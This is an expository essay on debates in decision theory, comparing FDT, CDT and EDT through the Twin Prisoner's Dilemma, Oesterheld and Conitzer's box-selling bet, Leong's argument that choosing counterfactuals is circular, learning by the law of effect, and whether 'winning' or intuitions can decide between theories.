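TDT is Yudkowsky's 2010 theory, which FDT replaced. Rob Bensinger, who took part in the conversation and published it, thinks the FDT paper was supposed to leave open the choice between causal and evidential versions but failed to make this clear. Demski would divide the columns further, by whether an agent identifies with one instance of herself, all her instances, or her whole policy. Someone who thinks only in terms of instances might take one box in Newcomb's problem and still be confused when the boxes are transparent, because there the predictor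 responds to what she would do on seeing a full box.

In the grid, FDT differs from CDT in two ways. A LessWrong essay of September 2022 argues that comparing their earnings is therefore a mistake. Every decision problem includes at least one agent, so a theory with a different *agent ontology*, or account of what counts as the agent, faces a different problem. The essay proposes choosing an ontology first and comparing theories only within it. FDT and CDT would then differ only in whether they update. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* divides the subject similarly, assigning updatelessness to commitment theory and leaving the dispute between causal and evidential reasoning to decision theory.

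The main example in the 2022 essay is the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two people who reason in exactly the same way play in separate rooms. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. A follower of CDT sees two agents and four possible outcomes. Whatever her twin does, she gains $1,000 by defecting, so both defect. If the agent is the algorithm that both people run, one agent acts in both rooms, and the outcomes in which only one person defects are impossible. The algorithm then chooses between $1,000,000 and $1,000 for each person, so it cooperates.

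According to the essay, FDT does better here only because it counts the twins as one agent. Updating plays no part, since neither twin observes anything relevant. To show that doing better in this way proves little, the author invents *genetic decision theory*, on which an agent is a set of genes. Identical twins are then a single agent, so the theory recommends that they cooperate, and it "outperforms" CDT just as FDT does, but nobody would conclude from this that we are our genes. The author compares FDT and CDT to two versions of utilitarianism that differ only on which beings are conscious. The two versions recommend different acts, but we learn nothing about ethics from that difference.

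The comparison with EDT also changes if an agent identifies with her algorithm. In the smoking lesion problem, such an EDT agent can reason that if her decision theory makes her smoke, she isn't like the smokers in the statistics. Smoking is then no longer evidence that she has the lesion, so she smokes, and FDT has no advantage over EDT in this problem.

Readers replied that genetic decision theory fails in a way that anyone can check. If a person who follows it faces an identical twin who follows CDT in the dilemma, she cooperates, the twin defects, and she gets nothing. One reader argued that someone who grew up with a twin and saw the twin make different choices should have known that the two of them were not one agent. The same reader thought CDT involved a similar error in Newcomb's problem, because its followers are "delusional" about having no copies of themselves.

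The essay's author agreed that the genetic ontology is bad, and argued that we should reject it because it leads to false predictions about what twins do, which we can discover without adding up anyone's winnings. Another reader proposed releasing the theories into a simulated world full of predictors and hitchhikers to see who wins. The author thought FDT's followers might well end up richer, but only because their picture of themselves was more accurate, and that the debate should be about that accuracy. A follower of CDT need not be deluded, since she could recognise that the predictor has a copy of her in his head and not care because she has no causal influence on it.

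In the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, a follower of CDT can correctly predict, with complete confidence, that her twin will defect and that each of them will leave with $1,000. Accuracy therefore counts against genetic decision theory but not against CDT. Followers of CDT and FDT disagree about what would have happened if she had cooperated, and no observation of the twins will settle that disagreement.

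The essay is less convincing when it says that FDT and CDT face different problems. Demski describes FDT's central idea as thinking "as if you have control over all your instances", which is a claim about what depends on an agent's decision. An agent can accept this claim and still regard her twin as another person with a separate bank account. A bystander could also describe the rooms and count the money without deciding how many agents there are. Two FDT followers would leave with $2,000,000 between them, and two CDT followers with $2,000. Both sides accept these figures and are considering the same problem, but they disagree about whether the figures give either twin a reason to cooperate.

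FDT's defenders might say that the value of cooperating with one's twin is obvious, and that any good account of agency has to accommodate it. The essay's author has some sympathy with this. But Yudkowsky and Soares recommend cooperation because of the money it brings, so they can't also take its value as the starting point of their argument. Thinking of oneself as an algorithm also doesn't settle what to do about people who are only similar to oneself. Nick Beckstead of Open Philanthropy asked how he could estimate how many extra votes his own vote brings to his candidate. Demski proposed using correlation, as EDT would, adjusted by forgetting "some" of what one knows.

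### A bet that takes money from CDT's followers

A two-boxer can explain why she ended up with less money by saying that her box never contained the million, but she would find it harder to explain a loss she could have avoided by walking away. Oesterheld and Conitzer construct such a case in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (2021). They point out that problems rigged against a theory don't provide a general way to make its followers give up money they could keep.

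A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday, the seller put $3 in each box that she expected him not to buy. Both believe that her prediction is right with probability 0.75. The buyer cares only about his average winnings, and he has no coin or other random device that she can't predict.

Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the buyer's probabilities that she expected him to buy box 1 or box 2, and let *p*₀ be his probability that she expected him to buy neither. These add up to 1. The chances that the boxes contain money are:

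- box 1: *p*₀ + *p*₂
- box 2: *p*₀ + *p*₁

The two chances add up to 1 + *p*₀, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more. Under CDT, that box is worth at least $1.50. It costs $1, so he buys it. But the seller foresees his purchase three times out of four, so the box he buys is worth only 0.25 × $3 = $0.75 on average. He loses $0.25 on average, and he would lose more to a better predictor.

This comes closer to a neutral score than anything in Newcomb's problem. Someone who declines neither gains nor loses money, whatever the seller predicted, so a CDT follower can't say that people who decline were luckier. The expected loss also doesn't depend on a rival theory's calculation, because once the buyer has paid, he agrees with the seller that his box is probably empty and worth less than he paid.

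Oesterheld and Conitzer then turn the expected loss into a certain one. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she offers to cancel the sale for $0.20. The buyer can't bind himself to decline on Tuesday, and he knows he will follow CDT and buy a box, at an average loss of $0.25. He therefore pays the $0.20, although he would have lost nothing by declining both offers. A buyer who followed EDT on Monday would also pay if he expected to follow CDT on Tuesday, so the loss comes from what CDT recommends on Tuesday.

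### What defenders of CDT can say

They might object that no one could predict the buyer well enough, but the seller only has to do slightly better than chance, provided that she adjusts the prize. If she is right 55% of the time and puts in $2.10, a buyer who follows CDT values one of the boxes at $1.05 or more, but the box he buys is worth about $0.95 on average. People are this predictable even when it puts them at a disadvantage. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention a rock-paper-scissors program whose wins reportedly outnumbered its losses by 61% over roughly 2.2 million rounds.

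Tossing a coin would help, since a buyer whose choice the seller couldn't predict would gain $0.50 on average. But CDT never requires him to toss it. At most, he is indifferent between the boxes, and if he breaks ties alphabetically, he will go on losing. The seller can also watch for a coin and empty both boxes if she sees one. Tossing it would then cause a loss, so a CDT follower won't toss it and will buy as before.

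Schwarz, in *More troublesome sequential choices*, rejects Oesterheld and Conitzer's version of CDT, which evaluates the boxes using the buyer's beliefs from before he began to deliberate. Schwarz thinks an option must still look best at the moment of choosing it. Neither box meets this condition, because deciding on one makes the other look better, and declining to buy doesn't meet it either. The buyer should therefore remain undecided. If the seller can't foresee how this indecision will end, the buyer makes a profit on average and does better than followers of EDT, who buy nothing.

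If she can foresee it, the problem has no stable solution. Schwarz finds it intuitive that declining is then better than buying, but he could also understand someone who said that there is no rational advice to give. In a summary of a related post, he admits that he isn't sure what to say about problems of this kind. His reply protects CDT from the charge that it recommends a losing purchase, but it doesn't give a predictable buyer a rule that would have her keep her dollar.

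Other defenders might accept the loss but question what it proves. CDT's advice already changes once Newcomb's predictor has made his prediction, so a change between Monday and Tuesday might seem no worse. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that the advice changes in Newcomb's problem because the agent loses her influence over the box when the predictor studies her, and no such event happens between Monday and Tuesday. They add that some of the most influential arguments for maximising expected utility rely on guaranteed losses like this one, and that it would be odd to accept those arguments but reject the same kind of argument against CDT.

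Schwarz takes a related case from Dmitri Gallow. An agent picks one of three boxes, A, B or C, arranged in a circle, and may then pay $60 to swap it for the next one. A predictor has put nothing in the box she expects the agent to end up with, $100 in the one after it and a $100 debt in the one before. Suppose the agent picks A. If the agent is going to swap, A probably holds the debt and B nothing. If not, A probably holds nothing and B $100. Either way, B is worth $100 more than A, so an agent who follows CDT pays to swap and ends up $60 poorer. Followers of EDT don't swap, and they break even.

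Schwarz replies that the setup favours EDT's followers, much as Newcomb's problem does. Box A is empty when a follower of EDT picks it, but holds a debt when a follower of CDT does. This is a fair reply for someone who judges acts with the contents of the boxes held fixed. It can't be made against Oesterheld and Conitzer's seller, because a buyer who walks away from her loses nothing whichever theory he follows.

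### Whether the bet favours FDT

Oesterheld and Conitzer call their bet "a devastating counterexample to orthodox, two-boxing CDT". They also say that defenders of one-boxing theories, including Levinstein and Soares's version of FDT, could cite it against CDT. An FDT buyer who thinks the prediction depends on her decision expects to lose $0.25 on either box, so she declines. But an EDT buyer also declines, so the bet gives no reason to prefer FDT to EDT.

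Causal theorists can also repair CDT without taking one box in Newcomb's problem. A buyer might take several sets of probabilities seriously and judge each option by the set least favourable to it. On one set, box 1 is probably empty, and on another, box 2 is, so he buys neither. In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing is worth $1,000 more than one-boxing on every set, so he still takes both boxes.

Another repair is to follow on Tuesday whatever policy CDT would have committed to on Monday. This avoids paying the $0.20, but it doesn't help when the seller offers the boxes without warning. It also makes the advice depend on trivial details. Suppose the agent decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, and the predictor scans her on Friday. She should then take one box on Saturday, because CDT would have chosen that policy on Thursday. If she had no peppermint decision to make, she would have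 no earlier policy to follow.

FDT's followers aren't completely safe from the seller either. The calculation that traps a CDT buyer applies to anyone who treats the prediction as independent of her choice. Suppose an FDT buyer is unsure whether to draw an arrow from her decision to the prediction, and gives the arrow probability *r*. If her chance of finding money in the better box would otherwise be 1/2, buying it is worth

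*r* × $0.75 + (1 − *r*) × $1.50 − $1

which is positive when *r* is below two thirds. If she already expects to decline, both boxes are more likely to be full, and she needs to be even surer of the arrow before she will refuse. In Newcomb's problem, a probability of about one in a thousand was enough for one-boxing. A seller who reached 75% accuracy by some means that the buyer didn't recognise as dependence could therefore take her money too. EDT would protect her, because it needs only the correlation.

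A rule against paying when one could decline for free would also count against FDT in counterfactual mugging, where its followers hand over $100 after the coin lands tails. They can defend this by pointing out that a policy of paying looked profitable before the toss. The CDT follower who pays $0.20 on Monday has no similar defense, because declining both offers would have left him $0.20 better off whether he judged it on Sunday, Monday or Tuesday.

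## The circle in choosing the possible worlds, and what breaks it

A follower of FDT who pays $100 after the coin lands tails defends her policy by counting what she would have won in a world where it landed heads, although that world doesn't exist. Anyone who ranks decision theories by their results must also count outcomes that never happened, because each agent makes only one choice at a time. Leong argues in *The nature of counterfactuals* that choosing the worlds for such a comparison requires already having a view about which worlds are possible.

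### How the circle arises

Leong's argument has five steps:

1. Other possible worlds don't literally exist. (David Lewis thought they did, and Leong rejects this.) Counterfactuals are therefore something that people construct.
2. People construct them because they are useful. An agent could expect the world to explode if she published a blog post. We don't reason like that because we think agents who do would get worse results.
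3. To say that their results are worse, we imagine agents who use different counterfactuals, place them in a set of worlds that we take to be possible, and compare their averages, medians or some other score.
4. We need a reason to use that set. Someone could instead use this world plus one with unicorns and fountains of gold. The natural objection is that an agent who built her decision theory on those two worlds would do badly.
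5. But "do badly" is another comparison over worlds that we take to be possible, so we are back at step 3.

Leong later offered a prize for the best response to this argument. In the announcement, *$1000 USD prize* (2022), Leong adds that step 3 uses counterfactuals twice, once to imagine adopting a different way of thinking and once to imagine the circumstances in which to test it.

Suppose that Ann considers only worlds like ours, while Bea gives a 50% chance to a world with a fountain of gold. An expedition to look for the fountain costs $100, and finding it would be worth $1,000,000. Ann values going at −$100, while Bea values it at 0.5 × $1,000,000 − $100 = $499,900. Both value staying at $0. So Ann stays, Bea goes, and each gives her own method the higher score.

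This will happen whatever the worlds are. If an agent uses a set of worlds W, she scores a policy π by

V(π) = Σ P(w) · U(w, π)

where the sum runs over the worlds in W. She then adopts the policy with the highest score. No one who uses a different set can beat her by this measure, because she has already picked the policy that does best by it. At most they can tie with her.

However, the circle is not completely closed. The proof assumes that an agent scores other people's policies the same way she chose her own, but a follower of CDT doesn't always do this. In front of the boxes she holds their contents fixed, but when she considers Garfinkel's operation she lets the contents vary, and she ranks one-boxers above people like herself. She can therefore start with one set of counterfactuals and conclude that she would do better with another.

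In *Getting Unstuck on Counterfactuals* (2022), Leong discusses a case of this kind from Stephen Casper. An agent outside the universe uses CDT to choose the source code of an agent inside it, and decides that the inner agent should follow FDT. Leong asks why anyone who has just rejected CDT should trust its recommendation. Leong suggests that relying on CDT in this way is part of reaching a *reflective equilibrium*, in which people adjust their principles and judgments until they fit together. They have to start from some framework, even if they later give it up.

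That is reasonable, but the decision theory an agent chooses depends on its starting point. Casper's outside agent chooses the code before any predictor has seen it. A follower of CDT who reconsidered halfway through her life would choose son-of-CDT instead, and would still take both boxes if the predictor had already studied her.

### Living with the circle

Leong accepts the circle. Yudkowsky had argued in *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom* that circular reasoning can be acceptable, and Leong thinks it may be no worse than reaching a point where one can give no justification. Leong draws a comparison with Immanuel Kant, who held that people bring certain basic concepts to experience instead of learning them from it. Leong counts possibility among these concepts. But Kant also thought we know about space and time this way, and Einstein's physics showed that experiments could change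 our minds about them. Leong therefore wants even the starting concepts to be open to revision.

Leong also appeals to evolution, which shaped human minds in ways that tie our ideas about possibility to the real world. This would explain why few people plan around fountains of gold. The explanation helps much less with Newcomb's problem. Leong admits not knowing how to turn these ideas into a concrete theory of counterfactuals, or how to reason within a circle in general.

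One reader of the prize announcement thought the circle was an instance of the "problem of the criterion", the puzzle that we need a standard to tell which beliefs are true, but need some true beliefs to tell which standard is right. If so, judging decision theories by results is no more circular than judging anything else. But circularity does little harm when people share the assumptions involved. Two weather forecasters who disagree about tomorrow share nearly all their assumptions about how to check a forecast, whereas one-boxers and two-boxers disagree about the assumption needed to compare their theories by results.

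### Causes without counterfactuals

The prize went to *Some thoughts on “The Nature of Counterfactuals”* (2022), by a LessWrong user called tailcalled, who agrees that people make counterfactuals up but thinks that causality is real. The argument uses entropy, roughly a measure of disorder. The laws of physics work almost equally well forwards and backwards in time, yet the universe has become steadily more disordered. Very few of the histories that obey those laws look like this. According to tailcalled, the best explanation is that the universe started in an orderly state and that each state produced the next. On this view, counterfactuals are altered copies of this process, as in Pearl's theory.

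On this account, evolution doesn't depend on imagined comparisons, because organisms with slightly different DNA really do live in the same world and some leave more offspring than others. We can say that causal reasoners became common, without saying that agents *would* do better if they reasoned causally. But tailcalled concedes that Leong's circle may return if we add that they became common *because* they reasoned causally.

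The reply also sketches a proof that someone who designs an AI system should want it to follow CDT. Suppose that two programs behave identically, except that one follows CDT in some decisions where the other doesn't. CDT selects the outputs with the best expected effects, so the designer should expect better results from the program that uses it more. The proof assumes that:

- the program affects the world only through its outputs
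- it has unlimited computing power
- the designer chooses between programs by their consequences.

As tailcalled acknowledges, none of these assumptions is realistic, and the proof fails for Newcomb's problem because the first assumption doesn't hold there. If other people can read the program's code, they can predict what it will do and reward it accordingly. Tailcalled accepts that CDT fails in such cases.

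A reader objected that much of the argument depends on determinism, not just on causality, and tailcalled agreed that this was the most likely place for a gap. Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't settle what an agent should hold fixed when she compares her options. A follower of FDT can accept every causal fact about the boxes and still think that other things matter besides causal effects. The history of our species doesn't help much either, since our ancestors probably met few predictors who were right 99% of the time.

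### Learning from what has worked

Experience can settle the dispute between Ann and Bea. If Bea keeps looking for the fountain and never finds it, she should come to doubt that it exists. Perhaps experience could also settle Newcomb's problem for someone who faced it many times and repeated whatever had paid best.

This simple way of learning is often called the law of effect. Oesterheld (2018), in *Doing what has worked well in the past*, shows that it leads to EDT, a result he describes as "trivial to prove". The reasoning is short:

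1. For each act *a*, the learner adds up her rewards from the rounds in which she did *a* and divides by the number of those rounds.
2. Over many similar rounds, this average approaches E(U | a), her expected utility given that she does *a*.
3. She chooses the act with the highest average. In the long run, this is the act with the highest E(U | a), which is what EDT recommends.

Suppose that she has played 1,000 rounds against a predictor who is right 99% of the time, and has made each choice in half of them:

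| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took one box | 495 rounds at $1,000,000 | 5 rounds at $0 | $990,000 |
| Took both boxes | 5 rounds at $1,001,000 | 495 rounds at $1,000 | $11,000 |

If she compares the averages on the right, she will take one box from now on. But a two-boxer could use the same records to compare the two acts within each column, where taking both boxes paid $1,000 more whether the opaque box was full or empty. Neither has made a mistake about the past. When the learner averages all her one-box rounds together regardless of what was in the box, she is already evaluating her acts as EDT does, so her experience can't show that this is the right way to evaluate them.

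*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) describes the evidence each theory needs. To apply EDT, one need only watch similar agents face the same problem and record what they do and what they get. To apply CDT, one would have to assign acts to them at random, in a way the predictor couldn't foresee. In such a trial, the agents assigned to take both boxes would get $1,000 more on average than those assigned to take one. A one-boxer could fairly object that the trial removes the accurate prediction that made the problem interesting.

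The learner also has to decide which rounds to count as the same problem. In counterfactual mugging, if she counts only the rounds in which the coin landed tails, she finds that paying always cost her $100, and she stops paying. If she also counts the heads rounds, she finds that a policy of paying earned $4,950 on average. Under the law of effect, she repeats what worked in similar cases, but the law doesn't specify whether the heads rounds are similar.

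She may even end up running the randomised trial on herself. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), Bell, Linsefors and colleagues studied learners that keep an estimate of each act's value and usually choose the act with the highest estimate. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows the probability *p* that the learner takes one box, but can't foresee each random choice. He fills the opaque box with probability *p*. Taking one box pays 10 if the opaque box is full and 0 if it is empty, and taking both pays 15 or 5 respectively.

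The learner's average reward is 5 + 5*p*, where *p* is its probability of taking one box, so always taking one box would earn 10 and always taking both would earn 5. Yet at any fixed value of *p*, taking both boxes earns 5 more than taking one. A learner that occasionally tries each act therefore starts taking both boxes more often, which lowers *p* and makes the box more likely to be empty. Bell and colleagues prove that if such a learner keeps exploring and settles on a policy, each act in that policy must be the best one given the policy itself. Here, that policy is always taking both boxes, which earns half as much as always taking one.

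If a learner was always taking one box when it stopped exploring, it could continue to one-box. Exploration would also do no harm if the predictor foresaw each act, as he does in most versions of Newcomb's problem, because the learner would then find that one-boxing pays better. A learner can therefore reach either answer from experience, depending on whether the predictor can foresee its experiments.

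Even the rewards may depend on a decision theory. Oesterheld (2019) considers an agent that tries to maximise rewards from an overseer, who sets them by calculating the expected utility of each act. In some situations, the agent's behaviour reflects the overseer's decision theory rather than its own. For example, an overseer who follows CDT and never opens the boxes might reward the agent for taking both.

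### What "winning" could mean

In *Winning isn't enough* (2024), Clifton and DiGiovanni extend the complaint to beliefs as well as decisions. They object to the idea, which they find common among people interested in AI safety, that we can choose between decision theories by asking which gets the most utility. They consider four things that "performing well" might mean.

It might mean never choosing a strategy that is certain to turn out worse than another. Nearly everyone accepts this requirement, but it rules out very little. The standard arguments show that a person who meets it behaves as if she had definite probabilities and utilities, but not which ones she should have. She needn't even use definite probabilities when she deliberates. She could put the chance of rain between 30% and 60%, exclude any plan that does worse than some other plan throughout that range, and pick one of those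 left. In the comments, the authors agree that if she picks again at every step, she must also exclude plans that looked worse from her earlier standpoint. The requirement doesn't settle Newcomb's problem either, since agents who follow the repaired versions of CDT turn down Oesterheld and Conitzer's losing bet but still take both boxes.

"Performing well" might also mean getting close to the best possible results after enough attempts. This assumes that the agent can see the results she cares about and try again after a failure. Clifton and DiGiovanni want to know whether particular interventions on advanced AI systems would prevent a catastrophe, and nobody can learn that by causing catastrophes and starting over. The agent in Bomb also has only one attempt.

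A third possibility is to judge a method by whether it has worked in the past, but past success is useful mainly as evidence of future success. Someone might trust her instincts about people but not about the stock market because she has some idea of why they work for one and not the other. Her trust then depends on her beliefs about why they work. If she could defend those beliefs only by citing the past success of her way of forming beliefs, she would also have to explain why that success should continue.

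Finally, a decision rule might count as performing well if it recommends the acts that already seemed right. Clifton and DiGiovanni think this amounts to abandoning the idea of judging acts by their consequences. A rule can recommend every act people find intuitive and still leave them worse off.

They conclude that we also need *non-pragmatic principles*, which people accept because the principles are plausible in themselves. Examples are Occam's razor, which favours simpler hypotheses, and the principle of indifference, which gives equal probabilities to possibilities when there is no reason to favour any of them. We cannot defend Occam's razor by its excellent record without already using the razor. As Yudkowsky has pointed out, the record fits equally well with the hypothesis that the razor worked until October 8, 2007 and then stopped, and we dismiss that hypothesis because it is more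 complicated.

A few such principles can give "doing well" a definite meaning, such as maximising expected utility given one's evidence and a prior that favours simple hypotheses. In Newcomb's problem, an agent might use that evidence and prior to estimate how accurate the predictor is, but CDT, EDT and FDT would still use the estimate differently. So she needs another principle to choose between them, such as that decisions should be judged only by what they cause. Clifton and DiGiovanni don't insist that any of these principles is objectively true, and suggest that people reflect on which they find most compelling, as they do in ethics.

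Some readers doubted the essay had much to argue against. One knew of nobody who believed that avoiding dominated strategies was a complete guide to action. Another replied that the essay had grown out of a widespread feeling that one-boxing is objectively better "because you simply obtain more money". A third thought "winning" was loose enough to include fitting the evidence and taking advice. The authors answered that this looseness was the problem, since people appeal to winning without defining it precisely.

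The best objection in the comments is that whether a strategy wins depends on which outcomes can occur. A table of payoffs for Newcomb's problem has four outcomes, but if the predictor is perfect, two of them never occur: taking both boxes and finding a million, and taking one box and finding it empty. When the boxes are transparent, a person who would take both never sees them both full. A strategy can therefore look dominated in the table and still win, because choosing it prevents the situation in which it would have lost.

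This explains well what one-boxers mean by winning, but it doesn't remove the need for a non-pragmatic principle, because a two-boxer can agree about which outcomes occur. Anyone who says that her choice helps determine which of them is real is assuming the dependence she denies. And if the predictor is only 99% accurate, all four outcomes sometimes occur.

### How anyone would recognise the true definition

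People who hold the definitional view can't avoid this demand by ignoring results. If one decision theory is the correct account of rational choice regardless of what its followers earn, there must still be some way to tell which one it is.

Philosophers often compare a theory's advice with their judgments about particular cases. *Egan and Agents* discusses an example from Huw Price about Coco, who loves chocolate and suffers from migraines. Chocolate doesn't cause migraines, but the early stage of a migraine makes people eat it. An intelligent person who had never studied decision theory would say that Coco should eat the chocolate. CDT gives the same advice, and philosophers usually take cases like this to favour CDT over EDT.

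DiGiovanni (2026), in *How to not do decision theory backwards*, argues against using intuitions in this way. Suppose a friend plays a new dice game at a casino because it seems obvious that he should. He hasn't worked out the odds, but he infers from this feeling that he will probably win. He is reasoning backwards, because he should use the odds to decide whether to play. In DiGiovanni's view, philosophers do something similar when they fit a decision theory to their verdicts. To say "I should choose A" is to say that there are decisive reasons for A, and a feeling that such reasons exist can't justify the choice in their place. DiGiovanni would use intuitions about verdicts only to discover possible reasons, and would then ask whether each reason is convincing in itself.

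For FDT, this method starts with two verdicts that DiGiovanni shares. It seems right to smoke in the smoking lesion problem, apparently because the point of a decision isn't to give oneself good news. It also seems right to cooperate in the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, because the twin is logically certain to do the same. But choosing an act because of what it implies about the twin looks a lot like giving oneself good news. FDT removes the conflict by treating the agent as an algorithm that acts in both twins' rooms. DiGiovanni feels more like a human being than an algorithm, and thinks that many of FDT's defenders accept this picture because it gives the answer they want, when what a decision-maker is should determine whether to cooperate. DiGiovanni cites Levinstein and Soares as an example.

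Some arguments about Newcomb's problem proceed in the direction DiGiovanni prefers. Carlsmith asks why, if physics fixes both the past and the future, it should be any stranger to think of oneself as making a difference to the past than to the future. Wolfgang Spohn argued in 2012 that a person who deliberates in front of the boxes is finding out what she was already committed to rather than deciding, much as someone asked for the first time whether there are polar bears in Africa finds that she already had a view. If her commitment to one-boxing came before the prediction and influenced it, even CDT recommends one-boxing. Spohn admits that it sounds strange to be committed to something one has never considered. A two-boxer can add that his argument doesn't apply to someone who really is still undecided.

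Someone who relies on verdicts might answer that verdicts can reveal good reasons nobody has yet stated. DiGiovanni replies that we have little evidence of this. People often discover the obvious reason behind an intuition soon after having it, so they know how well intuitions predict reasons of that kind. They have much less experience of finding obscure reasons. DiGiovanni says that intuitions about the reasons themselves needn't be judged by how well they predict, because they aren't predictions. For example, a person who finds it arbitrary to give different probabilities to the sides of a symmetrical die isn't forecasting what she will think later.

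That exemption is hard to accept on the definitional view. If there is a true account of rational choice, intuitions about reasons can be mistaken, just as intuitions about cases can, and it makes sense to ask how often they are right.

Reasons and verdicts are also harder to separate than DiGiovanni suggests. One of DiGiovanni's examples of a reason that needs no further support is that one should prefer A to B if A would certainly cause better consequences. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes is certain to cause the agent to have $1,000 more, so anyone who accepts this reason without exception is already committed to taking both. People who doubt it have probably been thinking about Newcomb's problem or something like it. When two plausible reasons conflict, a natural way to judge how much weight each deserves is to consider a case where both apply. The verdict on that case is then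 evidence about the reasons, even if it isn't a reason itself.

Matching our intuitive verdicts can't be the only test, however. A reader of *VDT*, a humorous post about decision theory, asked what use the formal theories are if the chatbot Claude's answers fit our intuitions better. A list of answers we agree with doesn't explain what makes them right. Verdicts are also better evidence when people share them. Nearly everyone would let Coco have her chocolate, but that counts only against EDT, since CDT and FDT agree. CDT and FDT disagree about Newcomb's problem, but Nozick found people almost evenly split on it.
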